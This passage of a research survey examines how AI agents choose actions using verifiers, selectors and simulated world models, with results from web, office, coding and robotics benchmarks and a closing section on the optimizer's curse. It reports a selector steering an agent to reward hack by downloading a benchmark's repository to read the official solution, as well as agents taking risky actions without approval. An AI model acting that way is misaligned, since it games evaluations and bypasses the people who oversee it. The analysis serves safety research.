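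The selector helped the two agents in different ways. K2-Horizon seldom ran out of context any more, but it still submitted wrong answers in roughly 20% of attempts. Qwen3.6's rate of wrong answers fell from 44.9% to 34.6% with eight candidates. One of its tasks was to reorganise a dataset with no more than 30 items in any folder. In three of four runs without a selector, the agent put about 330 files in one folder. With Kimi-K3 as the selector, two of the eight candidates contained a script to do the task, and Kimi-K3 rejected the one that would have put 31 items in the main folder.

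Kimi-K3 also caused an agent to fail a task that it got right on its own. The task required a report with fields named "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c", and the agent used these names in all four runs without a selector. With Kimi-K3 as the selector, six of eight candidates used the right names, but five of those wrote a script without running it, and the sixth would have crashed. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that used the names "a", "b" and "c" because it would run its script immediately. That script crashed too. The agent repaired it but tested the report against the same wrong names, and Kimi-K3 approved the submission because the test had passed.

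### Progress is not the same as safety

Bhandari and colleagues had another language model check runs on 36 of the tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. With four candidates, looping (repeating a failed action at least three times without changing strategy) fell from 24% to 10% of K2-Horizon's runs and from 42% to 26% of Qwen3.6's. Both drops were statistically significant, as were the drops in retrying without diagnosing the failure.

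The share of runs with "risky actions" (risky steps taken without explicit approval) did not change significantly. It went from 3% to 4% for K2-Horizon and from 10% to 3% for Qwen3.6. The baseline had only 36 runs per model, so 10% is three or four runs, and the comparison could easily have missed a real increase or decrease.

The pattern matches the instructions in the selector's prompt, which were to choose the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to penalise repeated failures and premature submissions. The prompt contained nothing about deleting data, affecting other people or whether an action could be undone.

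Selecting actions for progress may favour those with more effects on the environment. Compared with a random choice from the same candidates, both selectors more often chose actions that edited files, installed packages or ran tests, and less often chose actions that only read something. They also more often chose actions that chained several commands. A run with half as many turns could therefore change the environment just as much.

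In one case, the selector led the agent to cheat. The task was ambiguous, and the selector picked a candidate that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. It then repeatedly picked candidates that downloaded the repository and read the official solution. Reward hacking, which means passing the test without properly solving the task, was rare. The judge found it in 0.7% of successful attempts with a selector and 0.9% without one.

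### Checking only a few steps

On most turns, an agent does not need eight candidate actions. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that first scores the one action the agent has proposed. If the score is high enough, the agent executes the action. If not, the agent proposes more candidates, the model scores each, and the agent executes the one with the highest score.

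Zou and colleagues used trials in copies of the environment to train a small model to predict the outcomes of actions. They took 6,000 points from successful runs, collected different candidate actions for each, and executed the candidates in the copies. A larger model was given the results and wrote a prediction, an assessment and a score for each action. The small model, based on Qwen3.5-4B, then learned to produce all three from only the history and the action, so it guides real runs without access to the candidates' results.

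They tested it on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7:

| Method | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Agent's model picks one of three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Agent's model picks one of three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Small trained verifier, comparing candidates at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Oracle picks one of three finished runs | 82.2% | 3.00 |

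The trained verifier compared candidates at between one and two steps per bug. It beat every other method except the oracle and cost only 9% more than using no verifier, although this figure counts the small model as free to run. The gain is modest, and results varied between repeated runs by 1.4 points without the verifier and 0.9 with it. Zou and colleagues also chose the score threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 bugs, which may have inflated the result. The agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a better test because they did not tune its threshold to each version of the verifier. It improved by a similar amount, from 72.6% to 74.3%.

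The oracle's score shows that the agent often produces a correct fix within three runs. When the agent's own model chose among the finished runs, it achieved almost none of that potential gain, even though it could read everything that had happened in them.

The agent fixed 68.5% of the 202 bugs without a verifier. One version of the trained verifier raised this to 72.3% when it compared candidates at fewer than 1% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it compared them at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the training candidates, which came from several models, differed more from one another than those the verifier compared in real runs. In the earlier condition, similar candidates make g small, so even a small error ε can outweigh it.

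Telling the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and requiring those proposals to be diverse, also lowered its success rate, to about 70%. This was probably because producing alternatives disrupted its normal way of working.

### Verifiers that see the result and verifiers that do not

A verifier is *outcome-aware* if it sees an action's result when judging the action, and *outcome-blind* if it doesn't. Zou and colleagues compare the two on a single decision. A function in Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, was labelling some Mercurial code repository addresses as Git. The agent had read the function and its tests and confirmed the bug. Of its five candidate next actions, two rewrote the whole file and three only ran checks.

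The outcome-blind verifier chose a rewrite that fixed the reported addresses but still labelled every unrecognised address as Git instead of raising the error that the tests required. A second verifier, which was also given each candidate's output, chose the other rewrite, which raised the error but would have rejected valid GitHub addresses that do not end in ".git". A third verifier was given the outputs too, but first had to write a checklist of what the next action should achieve and preserve. It chose the reference answer, which was to run the reported addresses through the function again before editing anything.

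Seeing the output probably helped the verifier so little because a command that writes a file normally prints nothing, so the output could not show whether the new code worked. Running the project's existing tests after each rewrite would have exposed both errors. Output is useful to a verifier when it helps show whether the action worked.

The reference answer is also debatable, because the agent had already run the same two addresses and seen the wrong labels, and the other two verifiers scored that candidate lower as redundant. The case is good evidence of how the rewrites misled two verifiers, but weaker evidence that the third chose well.

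Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a larger comparison in *R2E-Gym*, although their verifiers judge finished runs instead of proposed actions. Their agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. They then ran it 26 times on each bug and had different verifiers pick a patch.

| What the verifier used | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| The patch alone | 37.6% |
| The patch and the full record of the run | 42.8% |
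| Results of running tests on the patch | 43.7% |
| The record and the test results | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 64.4% |

Jain and colleagues call the verifiers in the first two rows *execution-free* because they run nothing themselves. But the record of a run includes the error messages and test results the agent received, so only the verifier that read the patch without that record had no information about outcomes. It gained just three points over a single attempt, even with 26 patches to choose from.

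Jain and colleagues worry that the verifier relies too heavily on the agent's commentary. They show an example in which it accepted a wrong patch while giving the most attention to passages such as "Great! The fix works." Leaving the agent's thoughts out of the record reduced the success rate only from 42.8% to 41.4%, so most of the record's value seems to come from the actions and their results.

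The tests, which a trained model wrote, had a different weakness. For most bugs, fewer than a fifth of them distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Some tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Combining the two methods worked better because the score from the record limited the choice to promising patches and broke ties, while the tests supplied direct evidence about the code.

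Scoring an agent's next action with a verifier falls between retrying actions live and selecting among predicted outcomes. The verifier has the results of every earlier action, but not of the one it is scoring. It will therefore score a risky action more accurately if the agent has already looked up the relevant facts. For example, it can give a second welcome email a low score if the history shows the first one in the Sent folder.

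### Where a check matters most

Sending an email or deleting a file changes the live environment, while reading a record leaves it essentially unchanged. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this distinction matters on τ-bench, the simulated customer service benchmark described earlier. They counted the state-changing and read-only actions in each run and compared the totals with those of a successful reference run.

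For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action was associated with a 96% reduction in the odds of success, compared with 19% for each extra or missing read-only action. If an agent would otherwise succeed 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), one extra or missing state-changing action would lower its chance of success to 11%, while one extra or missing read-only action would lower it to 71%. Across three models and two sets of tasks, the reduction in odds for state-changing actions ranged from 55% to 96%.

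This result follows partly from τ-bench's scoring of the final database, because an unwanted change fails the task almost by definition, while an extra lookup cannot cause a failure. The figures therefore do not show that agents are worse at choosing state-changing actions. They do support checking those actions first, because mistakes in them have side effects and such actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps.

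Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard lets read-only actions run freely. Before each state-changing action, an auxiliary model describes the action in plain language and requests the user's confirmation. The system also repeats the rules to the agent and removes outdated material from its history. Together, these measures raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3-Thinking by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. The results do not separate the effect of confirmation from the effects of the other two measures. The user was also simulated and had been told what the customer wanted, so it may have caught more mistakes than a busy person would.

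The safeguard also doesn't cover every action. To avoid endless rounds of confirmation, the agent executes the action that follows the user's feedback without asking again. If the user rejects an email addressed to the wrong person, the agent's corrected version could go out unchecked.

The small verifier that Zou and colleagues trained instead triggers a closer look based on how good the proposed action seems. That saves money, but a harmful action that looks good passes without any comparison. A rule based on the type of action avoids this problem because it would stop every email, whatever its score. The verifier's prompts call for safe, non-destructive and reversible actions, but Zou and colleagues report only bugs fixed, steps and cost, so their results don't show whether this reduced harm.

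An unrelated benchmark, also called *SABER* (2026), evaluates coding agents on their actions and on the state in which they leave a project. Running the same agent on it with and without a selector could help show whether the selector prevents damage as well as failure, at least inside the benchmark's sandboxes.

### One real action per turn

When a verifier selects one of N candidate actions, only that action runs in the live environment. If it fails, the agent adds the failure to its history and chooses again, so a run can still be a series of live retries, though the verifier improves the choice at each step.

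In three of Bhandari and colleagues' examples, executing the chosen action exposed an error. In the first, the selector picked a script with the wrong field names, which crashed, and the agent repaired it on the next turn. In the second, five of eight candidates repeated a compiler command that had just failed. Kimi-K3 sensibly picked one that investigated the problem, but that command failed too, and the agent then found another way to run the compiler. In the third, the chosen action tested a web server's configuration and revealed an error from the turn before. These failures were useful, and they were harmless because they happened in sandboxes.

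On a live system, the risk of harm accumulates over the turns. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of doing harm. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 50% over K2-Horizon's original 70 turns, and 34% over the 41 turns it took with four candidates. But if the selector's bias toward larger, state-changing actions raised the risk per turn to 1.7%, the chance over 41 turns would be about 50% again.

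The selector also can only choose actions that the agent proposes. After a timeout, the best action may be to resend the email with its original idempotency key. If the agent includes the key in one proposal out of ten, at least one of four candidates will include it 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Otherwise, the selector may have only unsafe retries to choose from, and the one it picks will reach the mail service.

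## Choosing among outcomes simulated by a world model

A verifier goes straight from a candidate action to a score. A world model adds a step in between, in which the system writes out what the environment would look like after the action and then judges that description. If o_t is what the agent sees now, sim is the world model and score is the judge, the agent picks

a_t = argmax_a score(sim(o_t, a))

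which is the candidate whose simulated result gets the highest score.

For the welcome email, a verifier might output only a score of 0.3 for a script, while a world model might predict that the customer now has two identical messages, which the judge can compare with the request. The agent can also propose a next action from the predicted state, simulate that too, and judge the whole sequence. The small verifier that Zou and colleagues trained is a borderline case, because it generates a prediction before its score but never simulates further actions from that prediction.

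Some world models write out the entire next state. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), this works well for text games and short program outputs. A web page can contain thousands of tokens, and a click usually changes only a few of them, so world models for the web mostly describe just the change.

### Web agents that imagine the next page

Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer because web agents often cannot take back what they do. On one large shopping site, an agent can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. At each step, WebDreamer works as follows:

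1. The agent's model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. The world model, in most tests GPT-4o, describes how the page would change after each remaining action.
3. To look further ahead, it imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes that result too.
4. GPT-4o rates each imagined sequence on the 0-to-1 scale that Koh and colleagues used for real pages, and the system averages several simulations and ratings.
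5. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, the agent compared clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. It chose "Electronics", which scored 0.8. The agent plans again from the real page after every action, so a wrong forecast affects only one real action before the agent can notice. Control engineers call this scheme model predictive control.

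| Measure | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Real tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, VisualWebArena (self-hosted sites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Success, Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Success, Mind2Web-Live (real sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |
| Real actions per task, VisualWebArena | 3.4–5.1 | 4.1–5.2 | 9.9–13.6 |
| Seconds per task, VisualWebArena | 68–88 | 179–234 | 749–972 |

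On VisualWebArena, simulation achieved about 70% of the gain from real tree search with less than half as many real actions. The tests on real websites used only 100 and 104 tasks, so the gains there were 11 and 5 tasks, respectively. These evaluations measured success and speed, but not how many unwanted orders or changes the simulation prevented.

Most of WebDreamer's improvement over the reactive agent came from simulation. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the judge rate candidate actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than the reactive one. The quality of the world model also mattered. With a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, used without additional training, WebDreamer succeeded 17.2% of the time on VisualWebArena, no better than the reactive agent. After the model was trained on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the success rate rose to 21.9%.

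Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, had a similar worry that an agent might repeatedly buy a non-refundable plane ticket. They first tested what language models knew about the effects of web actions. Given a page, an action and two possible next pages, four leading models of the time picked the right page 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models then had to find the right action among ten. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time from the current page alone and 73% when it could also see the true result of every action. Accurate forecasts would therefore have helped a great deal, but even with perfect ones GPT-4o would have been wrong in over a quarter of cases.

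To train a world model, Chae and colleagues matched the elements of each page before and after an action and listed what the action had added, removed or updated. A language model condensed the list into a short description, which the world model learned to predict. Their agent chose better actions on two web benchmarks and was 6.8 times cheaper and 5.3 times faster than the tree search of Koh and colleagues.

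### Rendered screens and remembered pages

Later systems changed the form of the prediction. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where undo is limited and one wrong edit can spoil a document. The model first describes in words how an action would change the screen, then generates the resulting screenshot. For instance, an agent asked to protect a workbook with a password could preview three possible clicks and see that only "Protect Workbook" led to the right menu.

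Task scores rose only slightly, from 0.456 to 0.472 for GPT-4o and from 0.390 to 0.419 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Agents given both the text and the picture often scored lower than they did with no world model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 0.392 to 0.365. Guan and colleagues suspect that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other and that the agents had no good way to decide between them.

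*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded outcomes instead of generated predictions where it can. Explorer agents first click around a website and record what each action led to in a map of entries (o, a, o′), each giving a page, an action and the page that followed. When the main agent later considers an action, it looks up the recorded result, and it can chain several lookups to see further ahead. It discounts sequences that contain uncertain steps. If no agent has tried the action on that page before, the lookup returns a generic placeholder.

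With Claude Sonnet 4, WebATLAS completed 63.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 47.9% for the agent it builds on and 53.9% for the previous best system. Much of the gain came from the summarised map, which raised the base agent's score to 57.4%. A map of raw pages lowered it to 44.8%. Cheng and colleagues added the look-ahead and a planner together, so the look-ahead's own contribution is unclear.

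Looking ahead in the map executes nothing, so it cannot do anything irreversible, but the explorers had to act for real to build the map. This is harmless on a test site, but on a live shop the map could show what "Place order" does only if an explorer had placed an order. A recorded page can also mislead when hidden state has changed. For example, clicking "Send" twice may lead to the same confirmation page each time, even though the second click sends a duplicate.

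### Reading the live system without writing to it

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), released in October, describes a simulator that can look up what is in a particular company's database today. Neither a general world model nor an old map contains this information.

A shared company workspace with millions of records may be too large or too confidential to copy. An agent cannot safely make several attempts at once on the live system because the attempts can interfere with one another. For example, one attempt might delete a customer record that looks like a duplicate just before another tries to activate it. The second attempt then gets an error, although its plan would have worked on the system as it was at the start. Comparing the two attempts therefore doesn't show which plan was better, and the live system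 has lost the record.

Agentic World Modeling (AWM) runs all the attempts in simulation instead. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a simulator predicts how the live system would respond. The simulator can take up to six steps to gather evidence, using tools that read an item, list what exists, run an approved query or trace where something came from. It can also run Python on what it finds. The agent receives the predicted response and proposes its next action. Once all the attempts have finished, the simulator scores them, and the system carries out only the highest-scoring attempt in the live environment.

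The live system stays in its original state s₀ throughout. After an imagined deletion, a query still finds the record, so the simulator must track imagined changes and combine them with what it reads. Python helps when the response must be exact. To predict a document after a word replacement, the simulator can fetch the text and run the replacement instead of rewriting the document from memory. Without Python, success fell by about 4 to 8 percentage points on average, depending on the model and benchmark.

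The simulator chooses each query after seeing the result of the last one, which can greatly reduce the number it needs. Suppose a customer record names an account, the account names a policy, and the policy contains an exception that determines the response. If there are D such links, each with K possible destinations, a simulator that follows them needs at most D + 1 queries. A simulator that must choose all its queries in advance needs at least (1 − δ − 1/β)K^D to keep its error rate below δ, where β is the number of bits it has to recover. With three links, ten possibilities at each, a 10% error rate and 100 bits, the first needs at most 4 queries and the second at least 890. Li and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since the agent can often tell from the action alone which records matter.

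### How close the simulation came to real attempts

Li and colleagues tested AWM with three models on τ-bench, OfficeBench and AppWorld (a set of simulated everyday apps). A task counted as a success if the chosen attempt worked when the system executed it. With AWM, the average success rate rose from 48.2% with one candidate to 67.0% with 16. With SIMIA, an earlier method that predicts each response in a single step from a fixed prompt, it rose only from 13.2% to 22.8%.

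That comparison favours AWM, because SIMIA often lacked the data it needed. In one example, the user asked how much money they had sent on a payment app that month. SIMIA's prompt contained no transactions, so it predicted that there were none. AWM found all 16 payments, totalling $1,029. A version of AWM that had to choose its reads in advance is a fairer baseline. With GPT-5.4 and 16 candidates, SIMIA averages about 20% over the eight groups of tasks, the version with advance reads 56% and full AWM 66%. Most of AWM's improvement over SIMIA therefore came from having the right kind of access to the data. In seven of the eight groups, choosing reads in advance reduced the number of tasks solved by exactly the same amount for GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is surprising for two such different models.

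For a company that cannot copy its system, the practical alternative is one real attempt. Li and colleagues' figures allow that comparison, and also show what 16 real attempts would have achieved:

| Model and benchmark | One real attempt | Best of 16 simulated | Best of 16 simulated, four predictions per response | Best of 16 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 64.0% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
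| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 72.0% | 65.3% | 77.8% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 47.7% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5, τ-bench | 67.7% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5, AppWorld | 33.2% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5, OfficeBench | 52.3% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

Choosing among 16 simulated attempts beat one real attempt in five of the six cases. In the sixth, GPT-5.4 on AppWorld, the real attempt did better. A single simulated attempt did worse than a single real one in every case, by 3 to 20 points, presumably because the agent had planned around simulated responses that the real system would not give. Choosing among many attempts usually made up for this, as did predicting each response four times and combining the results.

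Li and colleagues also measured prediction accuracy directly, using Qwen3.5. AWM predicted the next response correctly 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench and 41.1% on AppWorld. Many errors were probably trivial. In the payment example, AWM listed the transactions in the wrong order and got five comment counts wrong, but neither mistake affected the total.

WebDreamer carries out one action and then looks at the real page, while AWM commits to a whole sequence of actions that the agent planned without seeing any real response to its changes. An obvious safeguard for AWM would be to compare each real response with the predicted one and stop at the first important difference. WebATLAS does something similar by replanning when a page differs too much from the expected one.

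### When a read has effects

AWM's safety claim assumes that reading never changes the system. That holds in its benchmarks, but on real systems it depends on the query. Opening a message can mark it as read, so a colleague never notices it. Following a link in an email can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time password reset. A search through a paid service costs money, and a query to another company reveals what the user is interested in. AWM runs only queries from an approved list, so its safety depends on whether someone has kept queries with such effects off that list.

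A service might also slow down or block an account that makes too many reads. Sixteen attempts of 20 steps each, with up to six reads per step, could require 1,920 reads for one task, or 7,680 with four predictions per response. Each read may also expose personal data that the final action does not need.

A harmless read can still return outdated information. In the exactly-once experiments described earlier, the Sent folder lagged by two minutes, so a simulator that checked it straight after a timeout would have predicted that resending was safe. Other people may also change the live system while the simulations run, leaving the chosen plan based on old records. Some responses are not stored anywhere, so no query can reveal them, such as a customer's answer to a question the agent has not yet asked.

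### Recognising the better outcome

A good forecast is useful only if the judge can tell which outcome is better. Robotics research has tested this in detail with *world action models*, which generate an action together with a prediction of what the robot's camera would see.

In *Beyond Visual Quality* (September 2026), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues took 48 decision points from simulated kitchen tasks and sampled 16 candidate actions at each. For each candidate, they restored the simulator to the same state, executed the action and let the same policy finish the task. Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while choosing with an oracle succeeded 79.2% of the time.

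None of the three scores tested on these candidates beat random choice. The model's own value estimate reached 66.7%, as did a vision-language model that judged progress from the predicted images. Choosing the prediction most similar to the current image reached 68.8%.

The choice mattered at only 6 of the 48 points, because at the others all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed. At those six, fewer than one candidate in five succeeded. The first two scores never picked a successful one, and the third did so once, about as often as random choice would. Six cases are too few to show that the scores were worse than chance. A second test used 64 decision points from different stages of the tasks and executed each predicted action sequence in full. Random choice reached 50.2%, the value estimate 51.6% and the oracle 59.4%.

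The predicted images may have looked too alike. Across a larger set of decisions, the images for different candidates differed by an average of only 0.6% per pixel. When vision-language models rated the predictions during complete runs, one gave all the candidates the same score at 60% of decisions, and another did so at 79%. Yuan and colleagues could not determine whether the images lacked the crucial detail or the judges failed to detect it.

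WISE, a selector from November, did better. In *Seeing Through the Illusion*, Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026) use it to score four candidate actions on whether the robot could plausibly make the movement, whether the predicted video matches the movement the action would produce, and how much progress the last frame shows. The second check targets errors such as a video that showed a banana staying next to the robot's gripper when the real action pushed it away.

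On the RoboLab benchmark, WISE raised success from 6% (3 of 50 runs) with a single sample to 24% (12 of 50). On LIBERO, it raised success from 75.1% to 78.3% across 2,000 runs. Both improvements are probably real. The advantage over other selection methods is much less certain, since on RoboLab it amounts to two runs. Choosing among candidates also made each run take about three and a half times as long.

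The two studies used different robots, tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues' model produced a single future image, while WISE could use a sequence of frames, which may have made the candidates easier to tell apart. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how well an oracle would have done with their candidates, so WISE may also have missed much of the possible gain.

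### Agents that misuse a perfect forecast

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed forecasting errors by using an exact clone of the environment as the world model. They did this for four kinds of task, including navigation, robot manipulation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, an agent could try an action in the clone or carry it out for real. Strictly speaking, the clone is a resettable copy of the environment rather than a model that predicts outcomes.

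Of nine models, six did worse on average when they had the clone, one did the same and two improved slightly:

| Model | Success without the clone | Success with the clone | Runs that used the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Requiring the agents to simulate before acting lowered success further. Agents that ran more simulations also succeeded less often, although harder tasks may prompt more simulations. When the clone hurt performance, the agents had often got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. However, GPT-5 gained 12 points on FrozenLake, a game that ends after one wrong step, so better models may learn to use simulation where mistakes are final. These models are all from 2024 and 2025,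 and newer ones may do better.

The agents tended to simulate a single idea and look for confirmation. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several and comparing the results. The benefit of comparing outcomes would also explain why GPT-4o did well in Chae and colleagues' test, which showed it the outcomes of all ten actions side by side. WebDreamer and AWM build the comparison into the system, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate or how to use the result.

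Developers can also train an agent to predict outcomes, in the hope that it will act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any improvement comes from the predictions themselves. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, the household game used to test Reflexion. One copy was rewarded for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third at random.

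| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain in single-attempt success. The agent trained on mismatched observations predicted much less accurately than the untrained one but succeeded three times as often. All three kinds of training made the agents attempt fewer impossible actions and repeat themselves less. When the researchers stopped giving the agents a list of permitted actions, the agent trained on true observations succeeded in 9% of single attempts, compared with 14% to 15% for the other two.

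This experiment did not use predictions to choose between actions, so it is not evidence against WebDreamer or AWM. But it does mean that an agent's improvement after this kind of training is weak evidence that it predicts consequences better. A developer who plans to rely on the agent's predictions should test them separately.

### Errors that build up, and events the model has rarely seen

Small errors add up over several simulated steps, just as they do when an agent replays a long series of actions. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the best world models predict a single step in simple text games with about 99% accuracy, but AWM was only 82% accurate on OfficeBench. At that rate, if errors were independent and any error caused failure, a ten-step simulation would succeed only 14% of the time. AWM succeeds far more often because many of its errors don't matter.

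WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. With two or three steps it still beat the reactive agent, but by less. The model tended to make up helpful actions that were not available on the predicted page, so every sequence seemed to be going well and the judge could no longer tell them apart. Simulating one step ahead can still catch an irreversible click, because WebDreamer simulates each click just before making it. But it can miss a harmless-looking choice that causes trouble later, such as ticking a box that applies a new address to every order.

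World models also make mistakes when they lack information about how a machine is set up. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up script that deletes files from a folder named in a system setting. The world model predicted the outcome as if the setting existed, as it usually does on the service the script was written for. On the real machine the setting was missing, and the script deleted system programs instead. The paper also shows that attackers can manipulate a world model's predictions.

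A system can easily miss rare outcomes even when its world model gives them the correct probability. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of sending a duplicate email. If the system simulates the action three times, there is only a 6% chance that at least one simulation will show the duplicate. Even if one does, averaging the three scores will reduce its effect on the action's overall score.

The training data may contain few irreversible events. Gu and colleagues collected their 3.1 million interactions by letting a program click, type and select at random on public websites, and then filtered out failed and potentially harmful ones. Such a program will seldom complete a purchase. If one interaction in 10,000 did, the data would contain about 310 examples, and a model that never predicted a purchase would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure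 of how well a model predicts the actions for which a forecast matters most. A developer could collect more examples on test sites, where orders and payments have no real effect, but those sites may not respond as real ones do.

More data of the same kind would not solve every problem, because most of these models learn to predict what the agent will see next. After a purchase, that may be a page with the words "Thank you for your order". The model learns about changes to the hidden state, such as the charge to the customer's card, the email to the warehouse or a duplicate order, only if they appear on the screen.

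## Is selection by prediction safer, and is it still outcome optimization?

The case for choosing by prediction is usually a short argument:

1. A failed attempt in the live environment can change it, sometimes permanently.
2. Predicting an action's outcome changes nothing.
3. An agent that searches among predictions therefore exposes the live environment only to the action it finally takes.

The conclusion that selection by prediction is safer than retrying requires a fourth premise, that the action with the best forecast does no more harm than the attempts a retrying agent would have made. People rarely state this premise, and it is the weakest of the four.

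Sending an email, making a payment or deleting data changes the live environment, but a server usually rejects a malformed request without changing anything. An agent that retries only malformed requests therefore gains little from forecasting.

The second fails if querying the simulator alters the live system, for example by marking a message as read. It can also fail when people see the forecast. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that predicting an election can influence its result. Similarly, if an agent predicts that a customer will leave and staff then stop returning the customer's calls, the prediction may come true as a result. The private scores an agent uses to rank three scripts carry little of this risk, because only the program that picks the winner reads them.

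The third holds only for a single decision. An agent that makes 40 decisions takes 40 real actions, and when one fails, it chooses again.

As for the fourth, the three-outcome model included a verifier that made harm more likely than acting on the first candidate, but that verifier was biased towards harmful scripts. Choosing the highest score can cause trouble even when the verifier is unbiased.

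### The optimizer's curse

Even if a verifier's errors average out to zero for every candidate, the winner's score will be too high on average, because an error that raises a candidate's score also makes it more likely to win. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by that much on average.

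For N equally good candidates whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is at most σ√(2 ln N). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes that this limit holds even if the errors are not independent. For independent errors, the limit is somewhat above the true average:

| Candidates (N) | Average overestimate of the winner | Upper limit, σ√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
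| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

The overestimate grows slowly with N, but a large N is tempting when predictions take little compute. Hardly anyone would let an agent make 1,000 live attempts at a welcome email, but they might let it score 1,000 draft scripts.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that a person who picks the option with the best forecast may be making the best decision available and only overestimating how well it will turn out. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best, gives a formula for how much of the winner's apparent lead is real. If a share h² of the variance in scores comes from real differences between candidates, the winner's true lead over the average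 candidate is h² times its apparent lead. If real quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, h² is one half, and a larger search finds a better action even though it exaggerates the lead more. The best of 10 appears to lead by 2.18 and really leads by 1.09, while the best of 100 appears to lead by 3.55 and really leads by 1.77.

Selection by prediction can lead an agent to act when doing nothing would be better. The same paper considers a change that does harm of size e, measured with a normal error whose standard deviation is also e. The change looks beneficial 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53e. Suppose an agent has ten such actions to choose from, with independent errors, and acts if any of them looks beneficial. It will act 82% of the time, although it should never act. Requiring a predicted benefit of at least 2e reduces this to 1.3%, but the same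 threshold may not be safe for a longer list. With 1,000 candidates, it lets a harmful action through 74% of the time.

The choice can also go wrong when some forecasts are less certain than others. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. One of those labels reads 60, so anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. An agent faces a similar problem when it compares a familiar action with an unusual one. World models are trained on few irreversible events, so their forecasts for irreversible actions are probably among the least reliable, and unreliable forecasts are the most likely to rank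 first by luck.

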